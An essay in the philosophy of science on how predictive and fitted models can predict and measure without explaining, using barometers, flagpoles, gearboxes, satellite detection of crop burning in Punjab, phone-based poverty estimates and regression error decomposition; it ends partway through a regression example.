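# Measuring a system without explaining it: what predictive models do and do not show about what they model

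## Prediction, measurement and explanation as three separate tasks

Scientists fit mathematical models to data to predict values they have not observed, to measure quantities they cannot observe directly, and to explain why a system behaves as it does. A device or model can predict and measure well without explaining. The barometer is the standard example. A sharp drop in its reading predicts a storm, and the position of its needle measures the surrounding air pressure. But the reading does not explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both the drop and the storm. It does not explain the air pressure either, because the pressure moves the needle. Similarly, a regression equation or a trained neural network can predict and measure features of its target system, the part of the world it models, without explaining them.

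### What counts as success

A prediction is an inference from observed values to an unobserved one, which need not lie in the future. A doctor who infers last month's infection from today's blood test is predicting in this sense, and Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, likewise reads "prediction" as inference from the known to the unknown. Success is accuracy on cases that were not used to build the model. One common score is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where ŷᵢ is the predicted value in case i and yᵢ the true one. The formula does not include how the system produced yᵢ.

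A measurement uses a calibrated procedure to assign a value, with a stated error, to a quantity of the target system. A procedure is calibrated if somebody has checked it against a trusted standard or against the theory of the instrument. The measurement succeeds if the value agrees with the quantity to within the stated error. An instrument can fail this test and still forecast well. A barometer whose scale is off by a constant 15 hectopascals measures badly, but it predicts storms as well as an accurate one because a constant error doesn't change the size of a drop in pressure. Even an accurate barometer can lead to a wrong forecast if the pressure falls and no storm comes.

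An explanation is an account of why something happens. On the causal view, it must also include what would happen if someone changed parts of the system. Setting a variable from outside, rather than just observing its value, is called an intervention, and on this view an explanation succeeds if it gives correct answers about interventions. For example, someone who thought low barometer readings explained storms would expect a storm after pushing the needle down by hand, but pushing the needle does not cause one.

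### The thesis that explanation and prediction share one form

The most influential modern account of scientific explanation, Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), treats predicting and explaining as a single operation. It begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column first dips and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes room for the mercury; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim divide this explanation into antecedent conditions C₁, …, Cₖ (a glass tube, partly filled with mercury, in hot water) and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ (the thermal expansion of mercury and of glass, the poor conductivity of glass). Together these entail E, the sentence that describes the dip and the rise.

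On this account, an explanation of E is an argument that meets four conditions: E follows logically from the premises, the premises include at least one general law that the deduction needs, observation or experiment could in principle test the premises, and the premises are true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful").

Hempel and Oppenheim observe that the same analysis fits prediction, and that the difference is merely pragmatic. We call an argument an explanation if we already know that E happened and someone supplies the premises afterwards, and a prediction if the premises come first. They therefore accept that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises could have served to predict the event. "A tyre blew out" is thus an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident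 from the blowout alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that understanding why an event occurred means seeing that the laws and the circumstances gave reason to expect it. He and his allies also distrusted the notion of a cause and hoped to replace it with that of a regularity in nature. If they were right, any model that predicted faultlessly from true laws would also explain what it predicted.

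Salmon reports that Hempel later split the thesis in two. The first half holds that every explanation of this kind is a potential prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked it by pointing to evolutionary biology, where biologists can explain outcomes they could not have predicted. The second half holds that every nonstatistical scientific prediction is an explanation. If that were true, a good forecast would be enough to show that we understand the system, but some fairly ordinary examples count against it.

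The best-known example comes from Sylvain Bromberger, as Glymour notes in *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One*. A flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 40° casts a shadow of about 11.9 metres, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But the equation can also be rearranged as h = s · tan θ, so one can deduce from the shadow and the angle that the pole is 10 metres tall. This second deduction meets all four conditions and is a good way to measure the pole, but hardly anyone would accept it as the reason why the pole is 10 metres tall.

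The barometer example works the same way. Salmon supposes, for the sake of argument, that a strict law links every sharp drop in the reading to a storm. The law and today's drop then entail a storm, so the argument has the required form. Salmon also cites mariners who, long before Newton, knew how the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon. They could have written out deductions of the same form, but they had no explanation of the tides and did not claim one.

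Requiring the explaining facts to come earlier than the event would not save the thesis. Some cases do call for such a rule. For example, an astronomer can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon after it, using the same laws that work for positions before it. Hempel considered the rule and declined to add it. But a barometer drops before the storm arrives, so the rule would still allow the drop to count as an explanation of the storm. The rule also does not help with a case that Salmon invented and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. If all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, we can correctly predict that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

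Salmon faults these deductions for leaving out causation. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. A defender of Hempel could fairly answer that this helps little without an explanation of what causation is, which the next two accounts try to provide.

### Explanation by intervention and explanation by mechanism

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that to explain an outcome is to trace how it depends on other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E, where an intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only by way of C. Explaining why E has the value e requires a true causal generalisation E = f(C) and the fact that C has the value c, from which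 e follows. The function f must also give the values that E would take if C were different. Coulomb's law explains the field around a long straight charged wire partly because it also yields the field for a wire bent into a loop. This account also handles the flagpole case, because lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering a lamp does not change the pole. Generalisations also differ in invariance, the range of changes over which they hold. Hooke's law fails once a spring is stretched too far, while Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider range of interventions. Critics may object that the definition is circular because an intervention is itself a causal notion. Woodward (1997) replies to worries of this type that an account can be informative without reducing causation to something else, since it can still disagree with its rivals about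 which explanations are good.

On the mechanistic account, explaining a behaviour takes more than identifying its cause. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Mechanists hold that an explanation must also describe the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the causal relations among them that produce the behaviour. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes Kaplan and Craver's version of this requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. Craver gives the example of a slide rule, which multiplies correctly by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, because log a +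 log b = log ab. Most people do not multiply that way, so the slide rule does not explain human arithmetic, even if its answers match theirs. Mechanists and their critics dispute how detailed the correspondence must be. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but omits the molecules responsible. Craver calls it a mechanism sketch, whereas others hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and some philosophers doubt that a model has to resemble its target at all to explain it.

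### Two gearboxes with the same behaviour

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this difference with a sealed box that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. The organisers of a public contest record hundreds of thousands of paired readings from the crank and wheel, and hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's reading from the crank's.

The teams do this by fitting their models, which means choosing each model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its output matches the data. Suppose one team proposes that the wheel makes θ turns for every turn of the crank, and in three readings the wheel turned 5.1, 9.8 and 15.1 times for 10, 20 and 30 turns of the crank. Least squares picks the θ that makes Σ(y − θx)² as small as possible, where x is the number of crank turns and y the number of wheel turns. This gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 700 /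 1400 = 0.5. Fitting a large neural network has the same aim, but the network has vastly more parameters, and a computer finds them by many small corrections instead of a formula.

A model with enough parameters can reproduce the data it was fitted to almost perfectly, including the measurement errors, and still predict new readings badly. Modellers therefore hold back some data for testing. In the essay's contest, teams fit their models to 70% of the readings, and the organisers keep the other 30% for the test. If the rule θ = 0.5 predicts 20 turns of the wheel for 40 of the crank, and the held-out reading is 20.1, the error of 0.1 counts towards the team's score. The winning entry, a very large blend of several teams' algorithms, predicts the held-out readings extremely accurately.

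The box might contain three gears in a row, or five. Each gear turns in the opposite direction to its neighbour, and the tooth counts of the middle gears cancel. With gears of 20, 35 and 40 teeth, one turn of the crank gives (20/35) × (35/40) = 0.5 turns of the wheel, in the same direction as the crank. Gears of 20, 15, 30, 25 and 40 teeth give the same result. The fitted value is right for both arrangements, and no number of further readings would show which one is in the box.

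We can therefore say that a model mirrors a system to the extent that it implies statements about the inside that somebody could check separately, and that could be false even if every prediction about the outside came true. A drawing of three gears implies such a statement, because somebody could open the box and count them, whereas the number 0.5 implies nothing about the count. The difference matters in practice when somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand did, or flips a switch on the lid that nobody touched while the organisers were collecting data. A person who knows the gears and can see what the switch does to them can work out what will happen, while the contest winner has only the old readings.

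A system's outside behaviour carries some information about its inside. If the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no flywheel, or only one too small to matter. Background knowledge can support more detailed inferences. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. In 1979 Jaynes combined Wolf's counts with what people know about the shape and manufacture of dice, and inferred that the white die was slightly shorter along the axis from its 3 to its 4 than along the other two. Anyone who found the die could test that with callipers. But Jaynes could not have drawn this conclusion from the frequencies without assumptions about how people make dice.

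### What data of one kind can settle

The gearbox problem is general, and probability theory can state it exactly. A probability distribution over observations lists everything one might observe and gives each item a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. For a barometer and the weather, the list has four items, because the reading either drops or stays steady and a storm either comes or does not. The data-generating process is everything in the target system, and in how people observe it, that produces the data, so a sticking needle changes the process even if the weather stays the same. This process determines the distribution. As observers record more days under unchanged conditions, the share of days with each combination approaches its probability. Even unlimited data of this kind can reveal only these probabilities. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give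 the same probabilities to all possible observations.

The records might also include air pressure, which is low on, say, 20% of days. The barometer drops on 95% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. Storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, regardless of what the barometer shows. The barometer then drops on 23% of all days. Storms come on about 60% of those days, compared with 22% of days overall, so the reading is a useful predictor.

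In this model, pressure (A) drives both the barometer (B) and the storm (S), so the joint probability is P(A) · P(B given A) · P(S given A). An absurd alternative, in which the barometer drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm, gives P(B) · P(A given B) · P(S given A). The first two factors in each product multiply to the joint probability of A and B, so the second model can match the first on every possible record, and their predictions differ only when someone intervenes.

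| Probability of a storm | Pressure drives the barometer | Barometer drives the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| On any day | 22% | 22% |
| On a day when the reading drops by itself | 60% | 60% |
| After someone forces the reading down | 22% | 60% |

Woodward uses this pair of structures to argue against an earlier theory in which Salmon tried to define explanation using only conditional probabilities. Salmon later accepted the point and gave up the theory.

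Held-out testing cannot break such a tie. The held-out days come from the same process as the days used for fitting, and both models give each day the same probability, so they score the same on every test set. Held-out testing can expose a model that has fitted the accidents of its sample, but not a wrong mechanism that gives the right probabilities. Breaking the tie requires another kind of data, which could come from moving the needle by hand or looking inside the gearbox. Statisticians call a structure or parameter identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling. Readings of the crank and wheel identify the ratio 0.5 but not the number of gears.

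The problem gets worse when a model contains a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that the modeller infers from what they do observe. Without pressure, the records again cover only the barometer and the storms. They give three independent probabilities (four that add up to one), while the model with a hidden pressure has five adjustable numbers. Many different settings of those five numbers reproduce the records exactly, and so does a model with no hidden variable, in which the barometer acts directly on the weather. The modeller calls the hidden variable "air pressure" because of what they know about meteorology, and the model would fit just as well if the variable had any other name.

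Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the confusion of explanation with prediction in statistics back to Hempel and Oppenheim. In her notation, a theory is a claim that one construct causes another through a function F. The researcher has only measurable stand-ins for the constructs, X and Y, and a statistical function f that links them. Explanation requires an f that matches F as closely as possible, but a researcher who wants to predict Y accurately may do better with a function that departs from F, even when F is correct. Shmueli also conjectures that social scientists almost always test causal theories with models of association, such as regressions on observational data, and rely on the theory to justify the causal interpretation.

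The same confusion occurs with newer methods. Zhao and colleagues examined social simulations in which large language models play the people, and found that researchers often judge these simulations by whether the output seems believable. Some researchers then use them to test interventions, as if the simulations contained a plausible mechanism.

Prediction is no less important an aim than explanation. Shmueli argues that a predictive model can reveal patterns that suggest new causal hypotheses, and that its accuracy provides a benchmark, because an explanatory model that predicts much less accurately has probably missed something. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, goes further and treats models in engineering mainly as tools for prediction. But Rowan also argues that only models that can capture the mechanism will predict well in situations outside those that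 supplied their data, which, if true, connects the two aims again.

Suppose a fitted model gives nearly the right probabilities to observations of some kind, under the conditions in which it was fitted. What conclusions does this success support about the values of the target system's hidden quantities, its internal parts and causal relations, and its behaviour after an intervention? If one of these remains open, what further evidence or assumption would settle it?

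## How a fitted model is used as a measuring instrument

A fitted model can supply the value of a hidden quantity more directly than it can supply any of the other conclusions. Like the barometer, it can do this without explaining anything, but somebody has to turn it into an instrument first. That takes several steps, and some of them can go wrong while the model still predicts well.

### From reference values to a reading

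Someone with an unmarked thermometer can stand it in melting ice, at 0 °C, and then in boiling water, at 100 °C. Say the column settles at 20 millimetres in the ice and at 220 in the boiling water. The two temperatures are reference values, known independently of the thermometer. A straight line through the two points gives height = 20 + 2T, where T is the temperature. To get temperature from height, a user rearranges this to T = (height − 20) / 2, so a column of 70 millimetres means 25 °C.

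The maker then compares the thermometer with a trusted one at other temperatures. If the two never differ by more than half a degree, the maker can state the result as 25 ± 0.5 °C. This error range applies only under conditions like those of the comparison, and it can be no more reliable than the reference values. Water boils below 100 °C on a mountain, so a maker who marked its boiling point there as 100 °C would make the whole scale inaccurate.

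A predictor becomes an instrument in much the same way. Researchers first collect labels, which are reference values for a limited number of cases, often obtained by direct observation. They fit a model that predicts the labels from data that are easy to get for every case. They then calibrate the model's output by comparing it with labels not used in the fitting, and report the errors they find as the error statement. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" more narrowly, for how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) Finally, they apply the model to cases without labels.

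*Are the AI models used in science really models?* (Moev, 2026) draws on the philosopher Eran Tal's distinction between an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome. An indication is a property of the instrument at the end of the measuring process, such as the height of a column or the digits on a clock. The outcome is the value of the quantity in the object under study. If a thermometer's column is 70 millimetres high when it measures air at 25 degrees, the height is the indication and the temperature is the outcome. Five thermometers in one boiling liquid may give five different indications, but the liquid has only one boiling point, and working it out requires assumptions about how reliable each thermometer is. In the philosophy of measurement, a model is the means of inferring an outcome from indications under such assumptions.

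### Measuring burnt fields from orbit

*Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial that went through all of these steps. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab burn the stalks left from the rice harvest because they have little time before they sow wheat, and the smoke drifts as far as New Delhi. In the 2019 season, the economists randomly divided 171 villages into three groups. Farmers in 51 villages got no offer. In 58 villages, farmers could sign a contract that paid 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre after an inspector confirmed that they had burned none of their fields. In the other 62, the contract was worth 800 rupees an acre, with a quarter or half paid in advance whether or not the farmer later burned.

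The economists could not rely on inspections to find out which farmers had burned their fields. Farmers with a contract had to request an inspection, which most did not do, and those in the control group had no contract and so were not inspected. Visiting every field would not have worked either, because staff could arrive before the burning, or after ploughing had hidden the traces. The economists therefore used satellite images. One set of satellites photographed each field in fine detail about every two days. Another passed about once a week and gave coarser images, but these included infrared light, in which burnt soil stands out for longer.

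In *Detecting Crop Burning in India using Satellite Data*, Walker, Moscona and colleagues (2022) built their detector from ground visits that yielded 441 burned plots and 240 unburned ones. They labeled a plot burned if any visit found signs of burning. Because a lack of signs did not prove that a plot was unburned, they labeled it unburned only if its farmer had called in an inspector at the right moment. They then fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a pixel as "burned" or "not burned" using a series of yes-or-no questions about features such as how dark the pixel became during the season. The forest's score for the pixel is the share of trees that classify it as "burned".

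In Tal's terms, this score is an indication. Walker and colleagues point out that it is not the probability that the pixel burned. To get an outcome, they averaged the scores over each plot and classified the plot as burned if the average exceeded a threshold, which they chose by comparison with the labels. They tested the forest on each plot after fitting it to all the others, because pixels from the same plot are so alike that a forest fitted to some of them would do misleadingly well on the rest.

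The most accurate threshold classified 82% of plots correctly overall, but only 63% of unburned plots, compared with 91% of burned ones. The researchers chose a second threshold to balance the two kinds of error, and it classified 79% of burned plots and 76% of unburned ones correctly. Across all the plots in the study, the estimated share burned was 81% with the first threshold and 66% with the second.

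This procedure does not ensure that the forest responds only to charred soil. In an early version, most of the predictions depended mainly on plot size. In the final version, one of the most important inputs was the number of images from the weekly satellite, and pixels with more images were more likely to be classified as burned. That number depends partly on clouds and haze, so the predictions depended on viewing conditions as well as on the state of the field.

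Using this detector, Jack and colleagues found that paying farmers in advance raised the share who burned nothing by about 8 percentage points, an 85% increase over the control group's rate. Paying them only after inspection had no detectable effect.

### Whether such a detector is a model at all

Moev uses this trial to argue that the deep neural networks in most sciences are measuring instruments, not models. He acknowledges that the trial used a random forest rather than a network, but he thinks the difference does not affect the argument. Other economists use networks on satellite images for the same purpose.

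His opponent, the philosopher Emily Sullivan, holds that networks function in science as toy models do. Toy models are very simple, idealised models whose main purpose, in her view, is to show how something could happen. One of her examples is a network that predicts diseases from medical records. It shows that doctors could in principle diagnose a patient from past records alone, but not how any particular patient fell ill. Moev replies that economists use networks to predict, for example, the returns on shares, and to measure quantities for an ordinary statistical analysis, rather than to show what is possible. In Punjab, the measurement produced a list of burned and unburned fields, and the analysis compared the three groups of villages.

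Moev thinks the network is not a model of the data either, because the list represents something in the world and the network is only the procedure that produces it. He compares this with the average height of a population, which represents a feature of that population, although the operation of averaging represents nothing. Using Tal's distinction between indications and outcomes, he argues that a network, like a thermometer, gives indications, such as "this field has burn scars", and that researchers need a further model to reach an outcome, such as "this farmer burned crop residue". Moev concludes that scientists who use a network gain pragmatic understanding, the ability to do what they want with a system, but not an explanation of it. He allows for exceptions in fields such as neuroscience, where some early networks were meant to represent the visual system.

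The conclusion about explanation seems right here, because even a perfect detector would not show why payment in advance worked. Jack and colleagues studied that separately by asking farmers about trust and cash shortages.

The boundary between instrument and model is less clear than Moev suggests. The labels recorded burning that people had verified on the ground, so the forest model fitted to them includes the step from scars to burning. On a thermometer, the corresponding step is printed on the glass, where anyone can check it. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of instrument. A classical instrument has a fixed mapping from observations to values, justified by physics, whereas a learned instrument gets its mapping from training data and includes inferences that scientists used to draw after the measurement. If this is correct,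 scientists who use a network as an instrument still need to ask what it assumes.

### Correcting a reading for known errors

A detector that is often wrong about single fields can still give the right answer about a whole district, provided that its error rates are known. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of burned fields that it flags, and let f be the share of unburned fields that it flags by mistake. If the true share of burned fields is p, the share it flags is

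reading = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

This is a straight line like the one for the thermometer, and it can be reversed in the same way: p = (reading − f) / (s − f). Suppose the sensitivity is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and farmers burned 30% of the fields. The detector flags 0.8 × 30% = 24% of all fields correctly and 0.1 × 70% = 7% by mistake, so it reads 31%. The correction gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 30%.

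The first of the two thresholds from Punjab has s = 91% and f = 37%, so its reading of 81% remains about 81% after correction, since (0.81 − 0.37) / 0.54 ≈ 0.81. The second has s = 79% and f = 24%, so its reading of 66% becomes about 76%. The correction reduces the gap between them from 15 points to about 5. The calculation is rough because the labelled plots were not a random sample of all plots.

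The formula also shows how a detector can produce a false effect. Suppose a payment leaves burning unchanged at 30%, but the farmers who receive it plough sooner after burning, so the traces vanish faster and the detector's sensitivity falls to 60%. The measured rate is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%. Compared with the control group's 31%, this would look like a 6-point reduction in burning. Correcting the measured rate with the control group's error rates makes the false reduction larger, as the last row of the table shows.

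| Group | True burning | Sensitivity | Reading | Corrected with the control group's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 80% | 31% | 30% |
| Paid, and farmers burn less | 20% | 80% | 24% | 20% |
| Paid, and burning is harder to detect | 30% | 60% | 25% | 21% |

The policy works in the second row and fails in the third, but the readings are almost the same. The researcher needs labels from the paid group. More images of the same kind would not help.

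Prediction-powered inference is a general method for using such labels. The researcher runs the detector on every field, has inspectors check a small random sample, and adds the average error in that sample to the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction over all fields + average of (truth − prediction) over the checked fields.

In the third row, suppose the detector flags 25% of 10,000 fields. Inspectors check 500 of them and find that 12% are burned fields the detector missed and 7% are unburned fields it flagged. The detector therefore reads 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 25% + 5% = 30%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the sensitivity fell. In a trial, the researcher would make it separately for each group.

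The method does not require a good detector, but a bad one adds little. In this example, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) is about 2.0 points, compared with about 2.05 for the 500 inspections without the satellite. A detector that was wrong about only 4% of fields would reduce it to about 1.0. Without a detector, the researcher would need roughly four times as many inspections to match that.

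The method assumes that the checked fields are a random sample of the fields in question, or at least a sample with known chances of selection, and that the checks are accurate. In Punjab, the checks don't meet the second assumption. The economists made unannounced spot checks on one randomly chosen plot for half of the farmers, but a single visit misses any burning whose traces have gone or that has not happened yet. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024), which reanalyses the trial, concludes that prediction-powered inference is biased there for this reason.

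The reanalysis instead assumes that the relationship between burning and the images is stable. Once we know whether a field burned, its appearance from above depends on the physical properties of the soil surface, which are plausibly the same across samples. On this assumption, the estimated treatment effect is substantially larger than a direct comparison of the predictions suggests. This is consistent with the formula, because if the error rates are the same in every group, the difference between groups in the readings is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.54 for the threshold the economists used. (The match is only approximate, because they counted a farmer as burning if the detector flagged any of the farmer's plots.) But in the third row of the table, the relationship between burning and the images is not stable. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on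 whether one has more confidence in the ground checks or in the constancy of the detector.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

Whether a field burned is a fairly plain matter of fact that inspectors can settle if they arrive in time, but poverty is harder to measure. Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* discusses a 2015 study in which Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used the call records of nearly all mobile phone subscribers in Rwanda. They phoned about 900 subscribers, asked a few questions about what the household owned, and combined the answers into a wealth index, the weighted sum that captures most of the variation between respondents. They then fitted a model to predict this index from the call records, though the study's title refers to predicting poverty and wealth. When they averaged the model's predictions by district, the averages had a correlation of 0.916 with the results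 of a national household survey.

According to Mussgnug, researchers who offer such a model to policymakers need to show that it predicts the index accurately and that the index captures the aspects of poverty that matter for the policy. The correlation of 0.916 supports only the first claim. Being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa, and long-term planning requires different information from short-term relief. Development economists often consult officials and the people affected before choosing an index. Mussgnug argues that machine-learning researchers sometimes choose one for convenience, and that calling it "poverty" makes their results look relevant to policy without such consultation. Mussgnug acknowledges that many others in the field do distinguish the index from the concept of poverty.

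Similarly, a model that predicts the cost of a patient's care very accurately may still be a bad measure of how much care the patient needs, because insurance affects what doctors bill.

A model can predict a good index accurately and still be a poor measure of what the index is meant to capture. Suppose the model's predictions have a correlation of a = 0.916 with the wealth index, and the index has a correlation of b = 0.7 with the kind of hardship that an aid agency wants to relieve. The correlation between the predictions and the hardship can then lie anywhere within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), or between about 0.35 and 0.93, depending on what causes the remaining errors. If people in the poorest villages share phones, a shared phone may look like the phone of one busy and prosperous owner, and the model will then be wrong about the people who most need help. But a family that loses its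 income may still own its radio and make fewer calls. The model could then track hardship better than the index does, although the difference would count as an error in a test against the index.

Psychologists have long faced the problem of whether intelligence tests measure the attribute, or construct, that their users take them to measure. They call this construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two accounts of it. On the correspondence account, validity is a property of the test and requires, for example, that the attribute causes the scores. On the argument-based account, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from the scores, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. They adopt the second account for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare machine-learning models. Their procedure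 is to state the intended conclusion precisely, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and restrict the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The same procedure works for the trial in Punjab. The conclusion that payment in advance reduced burning depends partly on the offer of a contract not having altered the detector's error rates. This is open to some doubt, because all the unburned labels came from farmers with contracts. Jack and colleagues tested for a resulting bias and found no sign of one. The spot checks, which involve no satellites, gave an effect of similar size, though with much less precision. In a phone survey the following June, farmers who had been offered payment in advance were almost 10 points more likely than the control group to report using a baler, a machine that bundles the straw. And if a contract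 by itself made burning harder to detect, the detector should also have shown a fall in burning among farmers whose contracts paid only after inspection, but it did not.

Each of these checks has a weakness. For example, farmers may tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear. But for faulty detection to have produced the whole effect, the checks would have to be wrong in the same direction for different reasons, which is unlikely. The trial provides much weaker evidence about how much farmers in Punjab burn than about the difference between the groups, since moving the threshold changed the reading of overall burning from 81% to 66%.

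### When two instruments disagree

Researchers who fit a model to the same task twice, with different inputs or different data, often end up with two models that predict about equally well. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that if such models are to count as measuring instruments, they must also agree with each other. She calls this measurement stability. In her notation, a measurement is stable if

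m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

for every pair of admissible models m₁ and m₂, every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The function φ turns the observation into the inputs that each model uses. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A model is admissible if it follows the stated training procedure and differs from the others only in ways that the usual tests of prediction leave open.

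Physical instruments satisfy this requirement fairly well. Thermometers may rely on the expansion of a liquid, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, but their readings agree apart from differences in calibration and noise. Žliobaitė holds that this agreement defines the quantity, rather than the construction of any one device.

Žliobaitė's experiment uses public air quality records, which contain temperature, humidity and readings from several chemical sensors. She fitted two linear regressions that infer the temperature from the other readings. Both use absolute and relative humidity. Model A adds the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B adds those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She fitted both to the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20%, and tested them on the last 20%, so that conditions had time to change. The two models had similar mean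 squared errors. Their error margins were about equally reliable, and random noise in the inputs worsened their predictions to a similar degree. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that we cannot interpret the outputs as measurements of temperature. In her view, we also cannot declare one model valid and the other invalid, because the disagreement shows that the measurement is not well defined.

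But Žliobaitė could plot the disagreement against the true temperature only because the records include it. Anyone with these records can subtract the true temperature from each model's reading to see which model is wrong, when, and by how much.

Suppose that at true temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, model A reads 11, 20 and 29, while model B reads 9, 20 and 31. They have the same mean squared error, but the difference between them runs from +2 to −2 degrees as the air gets warmer, the pattern Žliobaitė regards as a failure. A's readings follow the line 0.9T + 2 and B's follow 1.1T − 2. Reversing these lines, as with the line for the unmarked thermometer, gives the true temperature in every case. Real readings would keep some scatter, but recalibration would remove much of the systematic disagreement. Both models in the example are badly calibrated, but the quantity they measure is well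 defined. Žliobaitė agrees that temperature remains well defined and that the data can identify it. She writes that the training procedure leaves open the mapping from observations to temperature. This claim is weaker than saying that the models do not measure temperature, and the experiment supports it better.

Her definition also sets no tolerance for error. Two thermometers whose readings differ by 2 degrees can both measure temperature crudely if each has a stated error of 3 degrees.

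Still, a systematic difference between two models is a sign that an error margin may be too narrow in some conditions, which the usual tests miss. Researchers often calculate the margin from the average error over many records, so it can be right overall but much too narrow on the hottest days. Žliobaitė recommends that researchers deliberately fit several models, measure how far they disagree, and accept a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for more agreement. This is good advice even for someone who rejects her stronger claim. But she notes that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two detectors fitted to the same faulty labels could agree on every field and both be wrong.

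The reply also depends on having a thermometer. Once the thermometer is gone, nobody can tell whether the corrections still hold as conditions change. Some quantities have never had an equivalent instrument. If two models based on phone records disagree about which districts are poorest, a household survey can show which model comes closer to a particular index, but officials would still have to decide whether that index describes the poverty they want to reduce.

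## Regression: why a wrong model can predict better and why many models predict equally well

Regression means fitting an equation that predicts one quantity, y, from others, x₁, x₂ and so on. The two temperature models in Žliobaitė's experiment were regressions, and they predicted about equally well although they relied on different sensors. Such ties are common, and an equation that leaves out a real cause can even predict better than the true equation.

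### Three sources of prediction error

Suppose that y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the average value of y among cases with inputs x, and ε is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A researcher fits a model to a sample of cases and gets a prediction f̂(x). A different sample would have given a somewhat different prediction, so let m(x) be the average prediction over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. The error on a new case then splits into three parts:

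y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)].

Squaring this and averaging over samples and new cases leaves only the squares of the three parts. The cross terms average out to zero, because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the old sample, and because the predictions f̂(x) average out at m(x). Therefore

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + Var(f̂(x)).

The first term is the noise, which would remain even if the researcher knew f exactly. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over samples, usually because the equation has the wrong form. The third is the variance, which arises because the researcher has only one sample.

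Shmueli uses this formula to show why explanatory and predictive modelling differ. A researcher who wants to explain y tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict y will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more. But an unbiased model doesn't necessarily explain y. A regression of storms on barometer readings can be unbiased, even though the readings don't cause storms.

### When leaving out a real cause improves the predictions

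Suppose that the yield of a field depends on fertiliser (x₁) and, more weakly, on irrigation (x₂):

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.15x₂ + ε.

All three quantities are deviations from their averages, and x₁, x₂ and the noise each have a variance of 1. Farmers who use more fertiliser also tend to water more, and x₁ accounts for half the variance of x₂, leaving a residual variance of 0.5.

A model that omits irrigation loses only this residual part, because the fertiliser term captures the rest. Its average squared bias is therefore 0.15² × 0.5 = 0.01125. But it also has one fewer coefficient to estimate. Each coefficient adds σ²/n to the average variance of the predictions for the sampled fields, where n is the number of fields, so with 50 fields, omitting irrigation reduces this variance by 1/50 = 0.02.

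| Fields | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fertiliser and irrigation (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 50 | Fertiliser only (false) | 1 | 0.01125 | 0.02 | 1.03125 |
| 200 | Fertiliser and irrigation (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 200 | Fertiliser only (false) | 1 | 0.01125 | 0.005 | 1.01625 |

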